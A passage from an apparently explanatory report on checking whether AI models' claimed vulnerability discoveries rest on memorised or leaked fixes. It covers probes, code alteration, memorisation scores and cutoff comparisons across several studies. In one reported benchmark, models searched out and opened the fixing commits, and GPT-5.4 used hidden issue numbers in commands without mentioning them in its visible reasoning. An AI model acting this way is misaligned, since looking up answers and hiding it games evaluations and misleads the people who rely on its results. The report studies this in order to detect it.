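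The final scan works best after the search for earlier reports, because the finder then knows which identifiers and lines to look for. Similarly, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that AI models reviewing logs spotted shortcuts more reliably when they had the intended solution. A scan for known text can still miss a fix that the model read under another name, so someone should also check which files the model opened.

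Even a single commit can contain code that reveals the vulnerability. For example, newer versions of FreeBSD's source code include a copy of MIT's repaired function. The finder should search the files for related versions of the vulnerable code, then either delete them or check the log to see whether the model opened them.

A single failure in the clean workspace is weak evidence that the model depended on something in the original one. A model that finds a bug in 8% of its runs, as o3 did with the ksmbd bug, would fail 20 runs in a row about 19% of the time (0.92<sup>20</sup>). The finder should run the model many times in each workspace and compare how often it finds the bug, as Gupta and colleagues did with their containers. If the model keeps finding the bug in the clean workspace, it did not need to look up the answer, though it may have remembered it from training.

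### New bugs from old fixes

Reading a project's history is a normal way to look for bugs. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding model, treats reading an older commit during a bug-fixing test as ordinary debugging. It treats reading a later commit as a leak if the commit concerns the same bug and influenced the answer. For a discovery claim, older commits matter too, because a model that seems to have inferred a bug from the code may have drawn on a known fix.

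The Ghostscript bug that Carlini and colleagues reported in February 2026 is a good example of legitimate transfer, since Claude found it by following up an earlier security fix. According to a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026), which links to what appears to be a separate commit fixing the new bug, no release yet included that commit. So the earlier fix had not repaired this bug. But Claude turned to the project's history only after other methods had failed, so the finding is poor evidence that Claude would have found the bug without that history.

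Researchers have also automated this approach. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, started with 19,325 high-severity CVEs and identified 2,710 fixing commits. Their system uses these as follows:

1. It turns the fixes into 1,033 general rules, each with examples of faulty and repaired code. One rule, based on 13 CVEs in Python projects, covers programs that pass outside data to the command line without making it safe.
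2. It searches a new program for calls to the functions named in each rule, and discards the obviously safe ones.
3. It gives each remaining call to an AI model, along with the rule, and asks whether the call breaks it.
4. It tries to trigger the suspected bug in a running program.

The system reported 2,933 suspected bugs in 14 programs. For 644 of them, it obtained evidence from a running program, such as a crash, which suggests that the faulty behaviour is real. Someone would still need to search for earlier reports of each bug before calling it new.

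A search based on past fixes can work even when a weak model does part of it. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) searched more than 4,000 projects for incomplete fixes and risky code patterns. In an incomplete fix, for example, a developer may have added a length check to one function but not to a similar one. A small model ranked the candidates, and stronger models and human reviewers checked them. The researchers confirmed 187 memory-safety bugs.

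On its own, the small model could barely distinguish a vulnerable function from the repaired version, scoring 0.56 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bugs are real, but the searches that determined where to look and the reviewers who checked the results contributed most to finding them.

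## Testing whether the model remembers the bug

A search for earlier reports and fixes shows what the model could have read, but not whether the model remembers it. In the invented Tarnbox example, the fix came out 83 days before Example-5's training cutoff, so Example-5 may have learned about the flaw from it. The tests below check for signs that it did. They are worth running even when the search finds nothing, because it can miss a report.

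For tests that run the model again, the finder needs the exact version that reported the bug, with no internet access.

| Test | What the finder does | Result that suggests the model knew the bug | What else could cause that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book probe | Asks about the bug without showing the code | The model describes the root cause | A guess, or a hint in the question |
| Altered code | Renames, restructures or moves the faulty code | The model finds the bug less often | The altered code is harder to read |
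| Patched control | Shows the model the repaired function | The model still reports the old bug | The model calls most code vulnerable |
| Memorisation score | Measures how well the model predicts the text | The model predicts it unusually well | Similar text is common |
| Training-data search | Looks for the bug or its fix in the data | The text is there | The model saw the text but retained nothing |
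| Earlier model | Gives the task to a model that predates the text | Only the newer model finds the bug | The newer model is more capable |
| Transcript | Reads the log of the original run | The model mentions a published report | The model made the reference up |

### Asking about the bug without the code

In a closed-book probe, the model has to answer a question about the bug from memory. Suppose the Tarnbox flaw is in a function called `read_name()`. The procedure is:

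1. Decide what counts as a hit before asking anything. Here, the answer has to say that Tarnbox copies a file name into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length.
2. Ask a general question, such as "What security flaws do you know of in Tarnbox?", and then a narrower one, such as "What flaws has `read_name()` had?" Start a new conversation each time, and never mention the type of flaw.
3. Repeat each question many times, because the answers will vary.
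4. Ask the same questions about functions with famous bugs and about functions that do not exist.

The famous bugs show whether the model will answer this kind of question at all. If it can't describe them, its failure to describe the Tarnbox flaw is only weak evidence that it doesn't remember the flaw. The invented functions show how often it guesses. A buffer overflow is an obvious guess for any C function that reads names, so if the model also reports one in a made-up function called `read_owner()`, its correct answers about Tarnbox are probably guesses too.

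*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses closed-book probes to check a benchmark of 120 known bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. The bugs are ordinary failures, such as inconsistent data, but the same method works for vulnerabilities. In the main test, the model gets a failure report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to find the faulty lines.

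The researchers first had to stop models from looking up the answers. Their early workspaces still contained later commits, and the folder names included each bug's issue number. The logs showed models searching for the fixing commits and opening them. The researchers removed the later commits and renamed the folders. They also wrote a leakage guard, a program that searches the model's visible reasoning, commands and command output for the issue number. They discarded flagged runs and repeated them until they had three clean runs per bug.

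The guard flagged 102 of 360 GPT-5.4 runs (28.3%) before the clean-up and 4 of 360 (1.1%) after. After the clean-up, it flagged 4 runs by GPT-5.5, 3 by GPT-6 Astra and none by Claude Opus 5.5.

A model can recall a bug without mentioning its issue number, and the guard would miss that. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.4 without the code. They left out 54 reports that named a faulty file or function, and asked about each of the other 66 bugs three times in each of three ways:

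| What GPT-5.4 received | Share of faulty files it named | Share of faulty functions it named |
|---|---|---|
| Report and code | 76.0% | 46.7% |
| Report with the issue number | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| Report without the issue number | 42.7% | 21.1% |
| Project name and issue number only | 0% | 0% |

If GPT-5.4 had memorised these bugs together with their issue numbers, the numbers should have helped, but they didn't. In a separate test, it never produced the right issue number from a report in 360 attempts. This is fair evidence that it hadn't memorised the bugs with their numbers, though a model could remember a bug without its number.

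GPT-5.4 also named about a fifth of the faulty functions without seeing any code. The researchers suggest that it knew how the projects were organised or picked up clues in the reports, such as the name of a related class. A probe that describes a bug's symptoms will therefore get some correct answers even from a model that has never read about the bug.

The researchers also checked whether models scored higher on older bugs, which people have had longer to write about. Across 13 models, the correlation between a bug's age and the model's score ranged from −0.11 to 0.06, so age made almost no difference. But age is only a rough guide to exposure, because bugs from 2015 and 2022 could both be in the training data.

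Other probes have found more signs of memory. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025, as cited in Wu, He and colleagues, *BenchChecker*, 2026), several leading models named the files involved in SWE-bench Verified tasks with high accuracy, without any information about how the projects were organised. SWE-bench Verified is one of the best-known bug-fixing benchmarks, so its tasks are more likely than most to be in training data.

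### What 60 misses show

Suppose Example-5 gets no hits in 60 tries. If its true hit rate were *p*, the chance of missing every time would be (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the hit rate is about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick estimate of this bound.

With only three tries, the bound is 63%. The GPT-5.4 probes therefore show that the model rarely recalled such bugs on average, but they give very little evidence about any one of the 66. A finder who cares about a single bug needs to ask the model about it many more times.

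The bound also applies only to the questions the finder asked. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, so the faulty lines may cue a memory that the function's name does not. Example-5 could miss the flaw all 60 times and still recall it when given the code.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu and colleagues test whether a model has trained on a project by giving it the beginning of a piece of the project's code and checking whether it produces a distinctive word that comes next. They normally choose code that repeats within the project, because models memorise repeated text more easily. When they dropped that requirement in a test on the model StarCoder, the method recognised only 43% of the projects in the training data, down from 100%. A bug fix may appear just once, so a model can easily have trained on it without being able to recite it.

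A hit is much more informative than a miss. If Example-5 describes the missing length check in `read_name()` and doesn't report the same flaw in invented functions, it has very probably read about the bug or its fix.

### Changing the code

If the model relies on memory of the public code, it should find the bug less often in a version that looks different but works the same way. The finder can change the names, restructure the function (for example, turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop), or move the faulty lines into another function. The finder then runs the model many times on each version, including the original, and compares how often the model finds the bug.

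The renaming has to be consistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes between replacing a name with the same new name everywhere and picking a random replacement at each occurrence. Consistent renaming doesn't change what the program does, but random replacement makes it impossible to follow a value through the code, so even a model with no memory of the code would do worse.

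The new names should also carry about as much information as the old ones. Some of the changes in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) replace function and parameter names with random strings. Changing `name_length` to `qz7` removes the hint that the variable holds a length, which could explain some of the drop in performance. A synonym such as `label_size` keeps the hint, but it may be close enough to the original name to trigger the model's memory of the code.

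The finder must also check that the altered program still contains the flaw. *Beyond True or False* (2026) marked the root-cause lines so that its tool would not change them, compiled each altered program and had two people review it. Even so, 5 of the 100 programs failed the checks and needed revision. The paper used short artificial programs because automatic changes to real ones can easily alter the vulnerability.

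Leaving the root-cause lines unchanged preserves the flaw, but they are also the lines a model is most likely to remember. Someone testing a single bug can rewrite them by hand, then run the proof of concept to confirm that the flaw remains.

### Results from bug-fixing studies

Most experiments with altered code measure how well models fix bugs, not how well they find them. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of Java bugs. Each model tried to fix the original and altered version of each bug 10 times. The alterations replaced names with synonyms and made small changes to the code's structure.

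| Model | Bugs counted | Success on original code | Success on altered code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 |

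The researchers repeated the test with three of the models on GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o did slightly better on the altered code than on the original, and GPT-4o mini's drop of 8.7 points was not statistically significant. These results are consistent with the models remembering some of the older bugs. But the comparison is weak, because the models had fixed only 15 to 37 of the newer bugs.

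The drops in the table are also partly an artefact of how De Koning and colleagues chose the bugs. For each model, they counted only bugs that it had fixed at least once in the original version. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a certain bug on each try. It will fix the bug at least once in 10 tries about 40% of the time, and in those cases an average of 12.5% of its tries will succeed. A second set of 10 tries on the same code would average 5%, which would look like a drop of 7.5 points.

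This effect could explain almost all of StarCoder2's drop. It should be much smaller for Claude 3.7, which fixed most of its bugs reliably.

For some bugs, the difference between results on the original and altered code is far too large to be chance. Claude 3.7 fixed a bug in the HTML library jsoup in all 10 runs on the original code and in none of the 10 on the altered code. It clearly depended on something that the alteration removed, but it may have been relying on a familiar layout rather than a memory of this bug.

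Renaming alone is a weak test for the stronger models, because it rarely lowered the success rates of Claude 3.7 or GPT-4o unless the researchers also changed the code's structure. Smaller models can be far more sensitive to names. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes a vulnerability repair model that added the right safety check when a variable was called `plenbytes`. After the researchers renamed it `nbytes`, the model added an irrelevant function call instead and left the flaw in place.

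To separate memory from difficulty, the finder can make the same kinds of changes to a bug that the model cannot have seen. In this invented example, the finder has planted a similar flaw in a program written after the release of Example-5's weights:

| Bug | Found in original code | Found in altered code |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnbox flaw | 34 of 50 runs | 13 of 50 runs |
| Planted flaw | 33 of 50 runs | 30 of 50 runs |

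With 50 runs per version, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points could be due to chance. The planted flaw's rate fell by 6 points, so the changes did not make that code much harder to understand. The Tarnbox flaw's rate fell by 42 points, which suggests that Example-5 relied on its memory of the public code.

If Example-5 had found the altered Tarnbox flaw in 31 of 50 runs, the finder could say that the model did not need the familiar names or layout. But it might still have remembered a plain-English description of the flaw, which would apply equally to the altered code.

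Another test is to check whether the model gives an answer that fits the old code but not the new. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which Kong, Xie and Liu (2025) heavily altered bugs from Defects4J and checked whether models still produced the original fixes. A model that gives the old fix when it no longer suits the code is probably reciting it. This would be stronger evidence of recall than a falling success rate, because a model that was only confused by the changes would be unlikely to produce that particular fix.

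### Showing the model the repaired function

A model may remember that a function was vulnerable without understanding why. To test for this, the finder shows the model the vulnerable function and the repaired one in separate conversations, with the same prompt, and counts how often it reports the flaw in each. A report counts only if it names the right root cause.

Suppose the finder runs this test on Example-5 and another invented model, Example-6:

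| Model | Reports the flaw in the vulnerable function | Reports the flaw in the repaired function |
|---|---|---|
| Example-5 | 36 of 40 runs | 2 of 40 runs |
| Example-6 | 36 of 40 runs | 34 of 40 runs |

Example-5 is 18 times as likely to report the flaw when it is there as when it is not. For Example-6 the ratio is 1.06, so its reports are almost no evidence of the flaw. Either Example-6 recognises the location in the code but not the flaw, or it tends to report flaws in code that copies names.

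To find out which, the finder can test Example-6 on other safe functions that look risky. *RealVuln* includes such functions, for example a login function that appears to put a user's input straight into a database command but uses a library that makes the input safe. If Example-6 calls most of these functions vulnerable too, it reports too many flaws in general. The same tendency may be why GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw in FreeBSD's repaired function in all three of Fort's runs. If Example-6 is usually right about the other functions but keeps reporting the old flaw in the repaired one, it probably remembers that this function was vulnerable.

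Passing the test does not rule out recall. Example-5 might have memorised both the flaw and the fix, and could recognise the repaired code as safe. The finder can make this less likely by writing a different fix. The real Tarnbox fix sets aside as much memory as the name needs, so the finder could instead reject names that are too long.

The finder can also move the flaw as part of this control, by repairing `read_name()` and making the same mistake in a previously safe function in the same program. A model that reads the code carefully should find the new flaw. If the model instead reports the old flaw in `read_name()`, it is probably relying on memory.

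### Measuring how familiar the text is

Memorisation scores measure how well a model predicts a piece of text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood:

−log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it)

The score, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The score for the whole text is the average over all its tokens, and a low average means the text is familiar to the model.

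De Koning and colleagues combined these scores with their altered-code test. For the four models whose probabilities they could obtain, the average drop in success was largest for the fifth of bugs with the most familiar code, which supports memorisation as part of the explanation. But for three of the four, the drop grew again for the least familiar code. The researchers think the models' predictions for that code were so uncertain that any change could disrupt them. So even a real drop in success on altered code does not always come from memory.

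A low score can also mean that the text is ordinary. Almost any model can predict the next token of a standard loop, even in a program it has never seen. *SrDetection* (2026) deals with this by comparing a piece of code with renamed versions of itself. A model that has never seen the code should handle all the versions about equally well, so a clear advantage for the original suggests that the model has seen it before.

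Scores work badly for telling whether a particular fix was in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues tested four scores on three models whose training data is public, so they could check the answers. Accuracy was typically around 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many fixes are too small to change the score much. One fix in the astronomy library Astropy replaced a single `1` with `right`, and the versions before and after scored almost the same.

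Scores were much better at detecting whole projects. The simplest score, based on average likelihood, often reached between 0.75 and 0.93. But the finder would learn little from knowing that a model was trained on Tarnbox's code, since that code contained the flaw for years before anyone fixed it.

Calculating these scores also requires the model's token probabilities. De Koning and colleagues could not obtain them for Claude or GPT-4o, so a finder usually can't use this test on the models that make the most publicised discoveries.

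### BenchChecker's use of public history

*BenchChecker* avoids the need for probabilities. It first tests whether the model trained on a project by asking it to complete distinctive pieces of the project's code. Suppose a model would guess 10% of the missing words in a project it had never seen. The chance of at least *k* correct answers in *n* tries would then be:

<i>P</i>(at least *k* hits) = Σ<sub>i=k</sub><sup>n</sup> C(n, i) × 0.1<sup>i</sup> × 0.9<sup>n−i</sup>

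Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* tries out of *n*. With 50 tries, the model should get about 5 right by guessing. The chance of guessing 12 or more correctly is about 0.3%, so 12 right answers would be good evidence that the project was in the training data. The actual tool also gives more weight to words that are rare or hard to predict.

In the second step, which does not involve the model, the tool checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, because developers of code models usually collect recent versions. The two steps together scored about 0.9 on the same scale. The best evidence about a particular fix therefore came from the project's history and the cutoff date. A finder who has searched carefully for silent fixes already has both.

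Wu and colleagues then applied the tool to published results on SWE-bench Verified. They compared success on all 500 tasks with success on those whose fixes were probably not in the training data. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the success rate fell from 22.4% to 12.9%. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a much smaller relative drop, from 71.8% to 64.4%.

Some of the drop comes from a change in the mix of tasks. In the full set, 39% of the tasks would take a person under 15 minutes, compared with 32% of the 149 tasks that remained for GPT-5. On tasks that would take 15 to 60 minutes, GPT-5's success rate barely changed, from 68.6% to 67.1%. On tasks that would take one to four hours, it fell more, from 14 of 42 to 5 of 21, but two more successes on the remaining tasks would have made the two rates equal.

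These results suggest that newer models depend less on having seen the fix, at least for tasks of moderate length. Seeing the fix also doesn't always help. The researchers looked at 30 bugs that leading systems failed to fix even though the fixes were probably in their training data, and in 16 cases the systems looked for the bug in the wrong place. A model searching for new vulnerabilities has even less to guide it to the right function.

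### Searching an open training set

When a model's training data is public, the finder can search it directly. The search should cover the faulty line, the lines added by any known fix, unusual variable names and the description of the root cause. If the text is there, the model was exposed to it in training.

Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, which contains code up to September 2023. They found 85% to 100% of the projects in six bug benchmarks, and 62% to 79% of the fixes.

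About 3% of the Python fixes and between 10% and 12% of the Java fixes were no longer in the project's own code at the cutoff but remained in old copies. The finder should therefore also search for copies of the project under other names.

The date of a copy can also be misleading. In another test, Wu and colleagues looked at 580 projects created after the stated cutoffs of three models. Between 68 and 82 of them, depending on the model, showed strong signs of being in the training data. The researchers explain that new projects can reuse older code. One new project collected several Java teaching projects, including one that had been on GitHub since 2018.

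A search that finds no report of the bug is good evidence against exposure only if the collection searched contains all of the model's training data, including post-training data. Even then, the search can miss a paraphrase of the report.

Models with open training data also tend to be weak at this kind of work. StarCoder2, which trained on The Stack v2, fixed only 36 of the Defects4J bugs in any attempt, while Claude 3.7 fixed 409. For a closed model, the finder can search an open collection in place of the model's own training data. A closed model with a later cutoff could easily have trained on a fix that is in The Stack v2, but it may still have trained on one that isn't.

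### Trying an earlier model

The finder can also try a model released before the first public text about the bug (March 9, 2026, for Tarnbox). If that model finds the flaw in version 6.2 while working offline, then a model can find it without having seen the fix. This doesn't prove Example-5 found it the same way, but it removes the main reason to think Example-5 needed the fix.

A failure by the earlier model is much harder to interpret, because that model may just be less capable. Carlini and colleagues had two models, released about two months apart, try to turn a set of Firefox bugs into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

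The differences between models are smaller in other tasks, but still large. On the 120 bugs in *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, o4-mini located 42% of the faulty blocks of code, GPT-5.4 67% and GPT-6 Astra 73%. So if an old model misses a bug that a new one finds, the obvious explanation is the new model's greater ability.

Planted flaws can also help explain why one model finds a flaw more often than another. Suppose the earlier model finds the Tarnbox flaw in 3 of 50 runs and Example-5 finds it in 34. If they find similar planted flaws in 4 and 33 of 50 runs, the difference in ability is enough to explain the gap. If the two models do equally well on the planted flaws, Example-5 probably has an advantage specific to Tarnbox, and having seen the fix in training is a likely source.

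Sometimes no suitable model exists. For example, in 2007 MIT published the flaw that closely resembles CVE-2026-4747, long before any model could have looked for it.

### Reading the transcript

The original transcript may contain a direct sign that the model had seen the bug before, such as Mythos Preview's references to published walkthroughs for CVE-2024-1086 and other known Linux bugs. If the model was offline and nothing in its workspace mentions the source, the reference probably comes from training. The finder should check that the source exists and is older than the model's weights, because models sometimes invent references.

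Carlini and colleagues also describe two attacks that Mythos Preview wrote for other known Linux bugs. They concede that the model could have drawn on prior knowledge of these bugs, but they don't believe it did, because it had written equally sophisticated attacks on new bugs. Its attacks on new bugs are good evidence that the model could have written these two unaided, but weaker evidence that it did, because a capable model may still use what it remembers.

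A transcript that mentions no source is very weak evidence against recall. In GPT-5.4's runs before the *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* clean-up, the leakage guard found hidden issue numbers 1,007 times in the output of commands, 16 times in the commands themselves, and never in the model's visible reasoning. Many of the matches in the output may have been folder names, which the model could have ignored. But the 16 matches in commands show that GPT-5.4 sometimes used an issue number without mentioning it in its visible reasoning.

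Those runs left traces because the model had to type a command to look something up. The model can remember a bug without typing a command, so recall may leave no trace. Some developers also show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may omit a passing reference to an old bug.

The most useful evidence that a model remembers a bug is a detail it could not have found in its workspace, such as the name of the person who first reported the bug, the number of an old CVE, or a function name that appears only in another project. If Claude had written `svcauth_gss_validate()`, MIT's name for the faulty function, while searching FreeBSD code that did not contain MIT's version, that would have been strong evidence that it was drawing on its knowledge of MIT's code.

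## Comparing findings from before and after the training cutoff

The tests so far look for signs that a model remembers one particular bug. With many bugs, we can also compare the model's success rate on those that became public before its training cutoff with its rate on those that became public later. If the model succeeds mainly through recall, it should do better on the earlier bugs.

The comparison requires bugs with known publication dates, so researchers usually run it on old versions of programs whose developers have since fixed the bugs. The result describes the model's average behaviour, so it cannot show whether the model recalled a particular bug.

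### The odds ratio

Researchers often report the comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of finding a bug are the number of bugs found divided by the number missed. Suppose a model looks for 100 bugs from before its cutoff and 100 from after it:

| Bugs that became public | Found | Missed | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| After the cutoff | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

Dividing the odds after the cutoff by the odds before it gives an odds ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.43, or 0.58. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the model did worse on the newer bugs, as we would expect if it were recalling older ones.

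The 95% interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The calculation uses logarithms:

ln(0.58) ± 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/70 + 1/20 + 1/80) = −0.54 ± 0.65

Converted back to an odds ratio, the interval runs from about 0.30 to 1.12. It includes 1, so even a ten-point gap is inconclusive with 100 bugs in each group. With 400 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be 0.42 to 0.81. A test needs about 290 bugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 30% to 20%.

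A ten-point gain from having seen test data in training is realistic. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) deliberately included 20% of their test data when fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular task). This raised the model's F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, or 8 to 11 points on a 100-point scale. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of flaws it finds.

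Few benchmarks contain enough recent bugs to detect such an effect. *CheckerBench* (2026) asks models to write programs that detect known types of flaw. Only 3 of its 300 tasks involve a CVE published after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) has 16 post-cutoff combinations of agent, model and task, but they involve only three different CVEs. The paper does not report a combined success rate because it would count the same three bugs repeatedly.

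### Tests that tell the model about the bug

*CyberGym* (2025) has a larger group of recent bugs. In its main task, a model receives a program's source code and a short description of a known vulnerability, and has to build an input that triggers it. The paper compares four models' results on bugs from before and after each model's cutoff. The odds ratios below are calculated from its counts.

| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
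|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 1.06 (0.55–2.03) |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.55 (0.27–1.15) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 1.03 (0.51–2.09) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 1.17 (0.41–3.35) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that contamination had a limited effect. But every interval extends down to 0.55 or lower, so the data are also consistent with a large disadvantage on newer bugs. The intervals are wide despite the more than a thousand older bugs because each model has only 4 to 11 successes on the newer ones.

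When GPT-4.1 worked without the descriptions, which is closer to real discovery, it succeeded on 5 of the 142 post-cutoff bugs (3.5%), the same rate as on the benchmark as a whole. Five successes are too few to show that the rates are equal, but they show that the model could sometimes find a bug disclosed after its cutoff.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested an AI agent on 100 Linux kernel bugs in two configurations, Medium and XHigh. The agent received the fix for each bug and had to write a program that triggered the bug in the unpatched kernel. XHigh succeeded on 34 of 58 bugs from before the training cutoff (58.6%) and 22 of 42 from after it (52.4%), an odds ratio of 0.78 with an interval of 0.35 to 1.73. Medium's rates were 48.3% and 45.2%. In a repeat of the XHigh test with the same settings, the outcome changed for 18 of the 100 bugs and the overall success rate fell by four points, so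 XHigh's six-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance.

Both benchmarks give the model much of what it might otherwise recall from training. Remembering a fix helps a model little if it has already been given that fix. Recall should matter more in a discovery task, where remembering which function is faulty could save most of the work.

### How DeepBinary tests discovery

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find vulnerabilities without hints. Its benchmark, DeepBinary, covers 12 parts of the Windows kernel, including the code that handles disks, network traffic and the graphical interface. The agent receives the compiled program, because Microsoft does not publish the source. The prompt contains the program's name, the Windows version and a request for every distinct crash.

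In the main experiment, seven models each searched all 12 targets in the Windows build of December 9, 2025. Every search ran on a fresh pair of virtual machines, one running the target and the other running a debugger. The two machines could connect only to each other. The agent could reach only its model's API, and the researchers turned off its web search. Some agents tried to open Microsoft's advisory site but could not connect.

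The researchers processed each report as follows:

1. They ran the proof of concept on four fresh pairs of machines. At least one run had to crash.
2. An AI model, the judge, checked that the agent's explanation of the root cause agreed with the crash records.
3. The judge compared the report with earlier ones from the same search. It counted two reports as one bug if a single minimal fix would stop both proofs of concept.
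4. For bugs that passed, the researchers ran the proof of concept again on the Windows build of September 2026, which was nine months newer.

The judge infers the minimal fix from the written explanations but never applies it, so this is a weaker version of the one-fix test. The judge still grouped 48 reports of ten known bugs correctly every time, whereas grouping by crash trace would have counted 20 bugs. The researchers did not test the opposite mistake, in which the judge merges different bugs that crash in similar ways. When people reviewed the main experiment, they reversed none of the judge's 27 merges and added one.

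The models submitted 334 reports. Of these, 248 were unique among that model's own findings, 28 were valid duplicates and 58 failed the checks.

### Which findings a model could have seen

Windows has no public commit history, so Kim and colleagues built a tool, WinDiffer, to date the fixes. It matches a program's functions from before and after a security update and lists the ones that changed. An AI model picks out the changes that look like security fixes, and an AI agent works out which vulnerability each one removed. The researchers then review the results by hand. They dated 228 fixes released between January and September 2026.

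The proofs of concept for 110 of the 248 findings still crashed the September build. For each of the other 138, the researchers identified the update that stopped the proof of concept. They flagged the finding as possibly exposed if that update was public by the model's training cutoff. If the developer gave only a month for the cutoff, they counted that whole month as before the cutoff. For the three models with no published cutoff, they used the release date of the weights.

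This rule flagged 26 findings. The researchers added one from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because its proof of concept worked on the September build but failed on an October update that came out before the model. The total was 27 of 248, or 11%.

The results for GPT-6 Sol, which found the most bugs, show what the dates can separate:

| Status of the proof of concept | Findings by GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|
| An update had stopped it by the model's cutoff, April 20, 2026 | 5 |
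| A later update had stopped it by September | 65 |
| It still worked in September | 46 |

By September, the 65 bugs in the middle row were no longer new, because Microsoft had released updates that stopped their proofs of concept from working. But those updates came out after GPT-6 Sol's training cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have learned about the bugs from them.

A flag doesn't mean that the model remembered the fix, and an unflagged finding may still reflect something the model had read. For the four models with published cutoffs, the rule assumes that post-training used no material from after the cutoff. Using the release date of the weights for all seven models would have been safer and might have flagged more findings. The rule also covers only updates released after the December build, not older articles about similar bugs. For example, Kim and colleagues mention a 2024 study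 that reported several vulnerabilities in one of their targets, the Windows licensing driver `clipsp.sys`.

### What an odds ratio of 0.92 means

Kim and colleagues also used the 228 dated fixes to compare results before and after the cutoff. For the four models with published cutoffs, they checked whether each fix stopped at least one of the model's proofs of concept. They left out fixes they could not place before or after a cutoff. They compared older and newer fixes within each model and then combined the results, so that a strong model with an early cutoff would not distort the comparison.

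The odds ratio for finding bugs fixed after the cutoff versus before it was 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 1.83. If a model found 10% of the bugs that Microsoft fixed before its cutoff, this interval would correspond to finding between about 5% and 17% of those fixed later. The result therefore doesn't show recall, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect.

The interval is wide partly because the models missed most of the bugs. Only 58 of the 228 fixes stopped a proof of concept from any model. The pre-cutoff groups are also small, with at most 57 fixes for any model, because the other 171 came out between July and September, after every published cutoff.

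A ratio near 1 would also be weaker evidence against recall here than in open-source software. Windows updates contain compiled code, with no commit message or readable comparison of the old and new lines. A model could therefore have learned little about fixes released before its training cutoff, but might still recall a well-documented bug in an open-source program.

### What a surviving crash shows

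Kim and colleagues call a bug a zero-day as of the September build if its proof of concept still crashes that build. They count 146 such bugs after removing duplicates between models and adding a second experiment with different analysis tools.

A surviving crash shows that no update had stopped the proof of concept by September. It does not show that Microsoft was unaware of the bug, which the ordinary definition of a zero-day requires. Microsoft might have been testing a fix or have decided the bug was too minor to repair.

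The severity of the surviving bugs makes this a real possibility:

| Most serious effect | Findings | Still crashing in September |
|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code remotely | 38 | 6 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 26 | 4 |
| Leaking information | 114 | 50 |
| Crashing the system | 70 | 50 |

Updates stopped 54 of the 64 findings in the two most serious groups from working, and in 48 of those cases they fixed the defect the model had reported. So Microsoft evidently knew about most of the serious bugs by September. The findings that still work are mainly less serious bugs, which a company may know about and leave for later. Repeating the crash can't show whether Microsoft already knew about these bugs, but the company could check them against its private reports.

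### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Calibration Without Comprehension* found no measurable advantage from contamination. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues found in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* that F1 scores were about 20 points lower on private code (on a 100-point scale). They see this as strong evidence that contamination inflates results.

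Dozono and colleagues tested five models on 100 publicly known vulnerabilities in Java programs and 35 in Teamscale, a commercial program whose source code is not public. For each vulnerability, they gave the model the pre-fix versions of the files that the developers had changed to fix it. The model succeeded if it named at least one of the methods (Java's term for functions) that needed fixing. They also grouped the public vulnerabilities by the year of their CVE.

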